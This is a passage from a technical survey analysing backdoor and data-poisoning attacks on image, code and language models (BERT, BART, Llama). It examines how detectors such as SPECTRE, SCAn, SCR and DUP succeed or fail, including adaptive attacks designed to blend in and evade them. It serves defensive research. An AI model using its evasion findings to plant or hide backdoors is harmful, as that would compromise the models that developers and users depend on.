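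This suggests that the cause is the covariance estimate, not a small ρ. SCAn found at least 96% of the poisons in both attacks, so the clean and poisoned images were separable. A robust estimator works on the assumption that most of the data are clean. When most are poisoned, it can fit the poisons instead, which makes the clean images outliers. The same reversal probably explains the Blended, Adap-Blend and WaNet results on CIFAR-100 and the COMBAT result on CIFAR-10. It doesn't always happen, since SPECTRE found 93% of the BPP poisons on CIFAR-100 at a poison share of 50%. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, where a third of the class was poisoned and SPECTRE did better than chance, the cause could be the covariance estimate, the number of dimensions or the score.

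SCR's trusted examples protect it from a poisoned majority, and it found at least 98% of the poisons in every attack. Its false-positive rates look low partly because they are calculated over the clean images in all classes. In the one attack that Yang and colleagues illustrate in detail, all the false positives fell in the target class. If that were true of every attack, the average rates of 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23% would correspond to about 20%, 43% and 46% of the target class's clean images. For TaCT on CIFAR-10, the share would be close to 60%.

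Even so, retraining on the filtered data reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-100, target-class accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 87.0% after training on the original clean data and 89.9% after removing all the poisons and nothing else. The average attack success rate fell below 1% on all three datasets. These results come from SCR's developers, who chose the poisoning rates.

### A class with only a few images

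Earlier, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave SPECTRE an even harder problem, a target class with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images. The paper studies a malicious company that offers dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, for example 50,000 CIFAR-10 images into 100. The company adjusts a trigger while creating the synthetic images.

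Across four datasets, two network types and two distillation methods, SPECTRE's accuracy ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. SPECTRE was perfect in two of the 16 settings, both with images of house numbers, and no better than guessing in eight.

Liu and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE is unreliable against this attack, but their setting rules out a dependable covariance estimate. The standard setup has ten distilled images per class, so even ten clean and ten poisoned images combined would vary in at most 19 directions. With equal numbers of each, no robust estimator could use the counts to identify the clean group. We can infer little about ρ from these results, since it could have been large throughout.

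Plain scoring did no better. The poisons had a lower average score than the clean images in 11 of the 16 settings, but this too follows from the design, because the means of two equal-sized groups are equally far from the overall mean. SCAn never identified the target class. Its highest test value was 7.08, just below its threshold of 7.39, and most were far lower.

### Mahalanobis scoring in language models

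*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to find triggered inputs to a language model after training. The defender has a model that may contain a backdoor and a limited set of clean texts. DUP computes the mean and covariance of the clean representations at three layers, chosen for separating the ordinary classes well, and measures how far each new text lies from the mean. It combines this distance with a score for how the representation changes from layer to layer.

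The table shows the AUC of the Mahalanobis part alone on a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. AUC is the probability that a triggered text scores higher than a clean one, so 50% is chance.

| Trigger | BERT | BART | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.9% | 85.7% | 95.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Biblical style | 88.1% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Sentence structure | 89.3% | 97.3% | 91.8% |

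DUP uses one mean and one covariance for positive and negative reviews together, as the earlier example did for flying and perched birds. A trigger that moves a text's representation along the line between the two classes could therefore look ordinary. DUP also shrinks the covariance estimate towards a simpler matrix, which can hide shifts in low-variance directions, as the ridge in Bera can. The high AUC values suggest that most triggers also moved the representations in other directions.

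For the rare-word trigger in BART, adding the second score raised the AUC from 85.7% to 99.3%. The network's activations therefore contained enough information to identify the trigger, but the distance at the chosen layers did not capture all of that information. Hu and colleagues do not report ρ or compare covariance estimates, so the loss could come from a small shift at those layers, the pooled covariance or the use of total distance.

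The choice of layer mattered even more for the combined score. With the rare-word trigger in Llama, the AUC was 51% using the first half of the layers and 90% using the second half. The trigger probably hardly separated the texts in the early layers, since the first result is so close to chance, as we would expect from Tran and colleagues' account of training. DUP's rule for choosing layers raised the AUC to 94%. But for the sentence-structure trigger in the same model, the AUC was 99% using the second half and 93% using the rule.

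A detector with a high AUC can also miss many triggered texts at a practical cutoff. Hu and colleagues set the cutoff to reject about 5% of clean texts. With the sentence-structure trigger in BERT, the complete method had an AUC of 90% but accepted 44% of the triggered texts.

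## What does an attacker give up by keeping the separation small?

Keeping the separation small usually makes the backdoor less reliable for an attacker who controls only the training data. The measured drop in attack success ranges from about one percentage point to more than thirty.

Starting from case A, where ρ is 6, the attacker can lower ρ to 3 by halving the shift, or to 0.6 by turning the shift onto the noisy axis, which gives case B. Both changes make the poisons look more like ordinary clean examples, so a network has less signal for learning the trigger.

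### Two different gaps

With relabelled poisons, different separations matter to the attacker and the defender. The attacker needs a triggered plane to differ enough from an ordinary plane for the network to be able to tell them apart, while the defender searches the bird class and measures how far the triggered plane lies from the birds.

A backdoor can work even when the separation between poisoned and clean representations is small. For example, it still works if the network places triggered planes in the middle of the birds, where ρ is zero. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, cite several attacks that achieve this by controlling the training process. An attacker who only supplies data cannot choose the representations and has to accept whatever the victim's training produces. What an attacker gives up by keeping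 the separation small therefore depends on how networks learn and is not fixed by geometry.

### A model with an exact solution

Seddik and Seddik calculate what the attacker gives up for a simple classifier of inputs. The two classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The attacker takes a share π of the examples in one class, adds a trigger of strength α in the unit direction v, and relabels them as the other class.

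The trigger affects attack success only through whitened quantities. One is A = αT, the size of the trigger's shift measured in clean standard deviations, where T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Another is the angle between the trigger and the class difference after whitening. Attack success also depends on S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), which is half the Mahalanobis distance between the classes. At S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93%.

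Suppose the trigger is at right angles to the class difference after whitening. Seddik and Seddik compare two cases:

- **Without feature learning**, the classifier is linear. The poisons tilt it against the trigger by an amount proportional to πα, and a triggered test input has itself moved by α, so the total push towards the target label grows as πα².
- **With feature learning**, the classifier also contains the square of one learned feature. The poisons give this squared term a weight proportional to πα². The term itself grows as α² on a triggered input, so the push grows as πα⁴.

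For rare poisons, the attack success rates approach

Φ(−S + ((1+2S²)/S) · πA²/(πA²+2)) without feature learning, and

Φ(−S + ((1+2S²)/S) · πA⁴/(πA⁴+4)) with it.

Without feature learning, an attacker who uses a hundredth of the poisons needs a trigger ten times as strong to keep the same success rate. With feature learning, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. The success rate levels off at the same ceiling in both cases, which is 98.5% for S = 1.5.

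The calculation assumes that the learned feature points along Σ⁻¹v, Fisher's direction for a shift along v. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16. Both values exceed the overlap of about 32% above which the πα⁴ rule applies at π = 1%.

The experimental support is partly indirect. The fitted curves match the theory on three image datasets, but the training points were drawn from normal distributions with the images' means and covariances, so the match mostly confirms the algebra. A separate table reports attack success on CIFAR-10 ships and birds, at π = 1% and α = 3, as 97% with feature learning and 28% without. The corresponding clean accuracies are 72% and 66%, which in theory should be nearly equal, so these numbers probably come from something other than the solved model. A more convincing result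 is that a weaker trigger was enough to attack an ordinary network, at every poison share, when its features could change during training.

The result only partly explains why a fixed number of documents can poison language models of any size, though Seddik and Seddik present it as an explanation. In their model, an attacker who spreads the same number of poisons over a hundred times as much data still needs a trigger 3.2 times as strong.

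### Rarer poisons lie farther out but leave less trace

Seddik and Seddik do not calculate what a defender would see in the covariance. The rest of this passage is an inference from their formulas.

The poisons make up ε = π/(1+π) of the examples with the target label. Because they come from the other class, their shift is 2μ + αv, which contains the class difference as well as the trigger. With the right angle assumed above,

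ρ² = 4S² + A²,

and the signature strength is

ε(1−ε)ρ² = π(4S² + A²)/(1+π)².

As π shrinks, the class difference contributes almost nothing to the signature strength. Without feature learning, a successful attack keeps πA² constant, so the signature strength stays near that constant however rare the poisons are. With feature learning, the attack keeps πA⁴ constant, so A² grows only as 1/√π and the signature strength falls in proportion to √π.

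The table uses the exact formulas for S = 1.5 and a 90% attack success rate.

| π | ρ, no feature learning | Signature strength, no feature learning | ρ, feature learning | Signature strength, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 6.3 | 12 | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 250 | 6.3 | 20 | 0.04 |

With feature learning, as poisoned examples become rarer, each one becomes easier to tell from a clean example, while the total variance they add shrinks.

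Plain scoring must therefore fail once the poisons are rare enough, unless the shift lies along the noisiest direction. After whitening by the true clean covariance, sampling noise is the only obstacle. If a class grows while the number of poisons stays the same, the signature strength and the sampling threshold both fall as one over the square root of the class size, so whether the top singular vector can pick up the poisons depends on their number and the number of dimensions. For the attack in the table, it begins to pick them up at about five poisons in 60 dimensions and about 330 in 4,096. Five is too few to trust a large-sample formula, and the defender would also have to estimate Σ.

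The formulas also show which directions allow a smaller trigger. The required strength is α = A/T, and T is large along quiet directions, despite the paper's wording. In the two-dimensional example, a trigger with A = 7.7 needs a raw length of 77 along the noisy axis but only 7.7 along the quiet one. The quiet trigger works just as well and is harder to find with plain scoring. Hiding in the noise therefore requires this attacker to use a much larger trigger and gives no protection against whitening. Seddik and Seddik placed the trigger along the noisiest direction in their experiments to imitate a stealthy attacker, but by their formula that direction requires the largest trigger.

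The attacker could instead point the trigger at the target class. If αv = −2μ, the poisons land exactly on that class's mean and ρ is zero. But at S = 1.5, a classifier trained on clean data already gives such inputs the target label 93% of the time. A classifier therefore learns nothing new from the poisons, and Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor.

All of this concerns inputs. A deep network can enlarge or shrink the same shift before it reaches the layer the defender examines, so the table does not predict ρ for real representations.

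### Attacks designed to blend in

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, and tested them in trained networks. The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled poisons, about 3% of the target class. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Removed by plain scoring | Success after plain scoring | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
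|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 96.4% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 62.0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 93.1% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons in all six ordinary attacks tested and almost none in the two adaptive ones. Random removal would have removed about 4%, so plain scoring still did somewhat better than chance.

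Adap-Blend uses the same trigger image as Blend, so the gap between their success rates shows how much attack success is given up for stealth. The gap was 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32 points, from 93% to 61%, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adap-Patch gave up much less. It succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 100% for a control attack that used the same triggers without the disguise, and the disguise cut SPECTRE's removal rate from 94.7% to zero. Success also depends on the victim's network architecture, which the attacker does not choose. On two other architectures, Adap-Patch succeeded 96% and 64% of the time.

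Qi and colleagues also varied the strength of Adap-Blend's disguise while keeping the number of mislabelled poisons at 150:

| Strength of disguise | Success, no defence | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Low | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Standard | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| High | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| Highest | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

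Keeping the separation small lowers attack success by 15 points without a defense but raises it by almost 70 points after SPECTRE filtering. Going beyond the high setting doesn't help the attacker further against SPECTRE, which already finds no poisons at that setting.

The attacker also gives up the option of adding many more poisons, because both attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 of them. But using fewer poisons is not enough on its own to avoid detection. With only 50 poisons, ordinary Blend succeeded 70% of the time, and SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisons.

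Some of what the attacker gives up appears only at test time. STRIP, a filter that overlays clean images on each input and checks how the prediction changes, caught 99% of triggered inputs in the version of Adap-Patch that succeeded 97.5% of the time. With a weaker test-time trigger, STRIP caught 35% and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. With a still weaker one, STRIP caught 5% and the attack succeeded 26% of the time.

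### Did these attacks lower ρ?

They probably did, but Qi and colleagues do not report ρ, and SPECTRE's failures do not establish it.

The zeros in the tables may be partly due to SPECTRE searching the wrong class. It had to choose one class to filter, and even random removal from the right class would have caught six or seven of the 150 poisons in a typical run. On a traffic-sign dataset, SPECTRE removed no poisons in three ordinary attacks, while plain scoring removed 71% to 98% of them. Against Adap-Blend on one of the other architectures, plain scoring removed 59% of the poisons and SPECTRE removed none. A small ρ would not explain why SPECTRE missed every poison when plain scoring removed most of them. When Yang and colleagues told SPECTRE the target class and used 500 Adap-Blend poisons on CIFAR-10, it found 83% of them.

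Qi and colleagues measure separation by the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score fell from 0.26 for Blend to 0.11 for Adap-Blend. It normally uses Euclidean distance, so a low value does not imply a small ρ.

Qi and colleagues' plots of the best separating boundary come closer to measuring ρ. They fitted a linear boundary knowing which examples were poisoned, and the poisoned and clean examples lay much closer together under the adaptive attacks than under ordinary ones. They acknowledge that some difference remained. They could have estimated ρ directly, because the representations had only 64 dimensions. With 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples, chance alone would produce an apparent ρ of only about 0.7.

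### Later attacks and the defenders' reply

Tests on other kinds of data often use only plain scoring. *CatBack* (2025), which presents an attack on tabular data, reports that plain scoring failed to detect or remove the poisons in more than 75% of cases. As case A shows, plain scoring can fail even when ρ is large.

The trade-off is clearer in code models, where Le and colleagues compared triggers that adapt to the surrounding code with fixed ones, at a poisoning rate of 5%. After the best plain filter, about 0.33% of the remaining data was poisoned in the adaptive attack and 0.17% in the fixed one. Yet the adaptive attack then succeeded 0% of the time and the fixed one 28.7%, so each surviving adaptive poison seems to have affected the model less. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) found something similar for images, using a different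 detection signal. When the attacker randomised the trigger, many poisons escaped detection, but most of those had weak triggers.

Defenders can also use information that the class's covariance leaves out. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SCR, which relies on trusted clean examples, caught nearly all the Adap-Blend poisons. Defences that repair the model do not need to find the poisons. In Qi and colleagues' tests, one that retrains the model with help from clean data cut attack success to 9.5% for Adap-Blend and 19.5% for Adap-Patch, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

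Two language-model defences do not use representation distances. *GradSentry* (2026) looks for poisons in the gradients, the changes to the model that each training example calls for. It still caught every poison on four datasets when ordinary content was added to the poisoned inputs to dilute the signal. *GradSentry* argues that this is because the malicious output, which had not changed, dominates the gradient. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects triggered queries at test time, in a set-up where a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. A backdoored model accepts less of the draft when the trigger is present. An attacker who trained against this signal could keep the backdoor fully effective, but the detector's AUC was still 0.92. When the attacker reduced detection to about chance, the attack success rate was 7% or less.

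*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests an attack that directly makes the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. The attack succeeded 81% of the time on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy was only 76%, low enough to raise suspicion in an ordinary accuracy test. The paper's defence reduced attack success to 1.9% and raised clean accuracy to 90%. The paper's explanation is that the resemblance depends on the attacker's own training objective and transfers poorly to a model trained without that objective.
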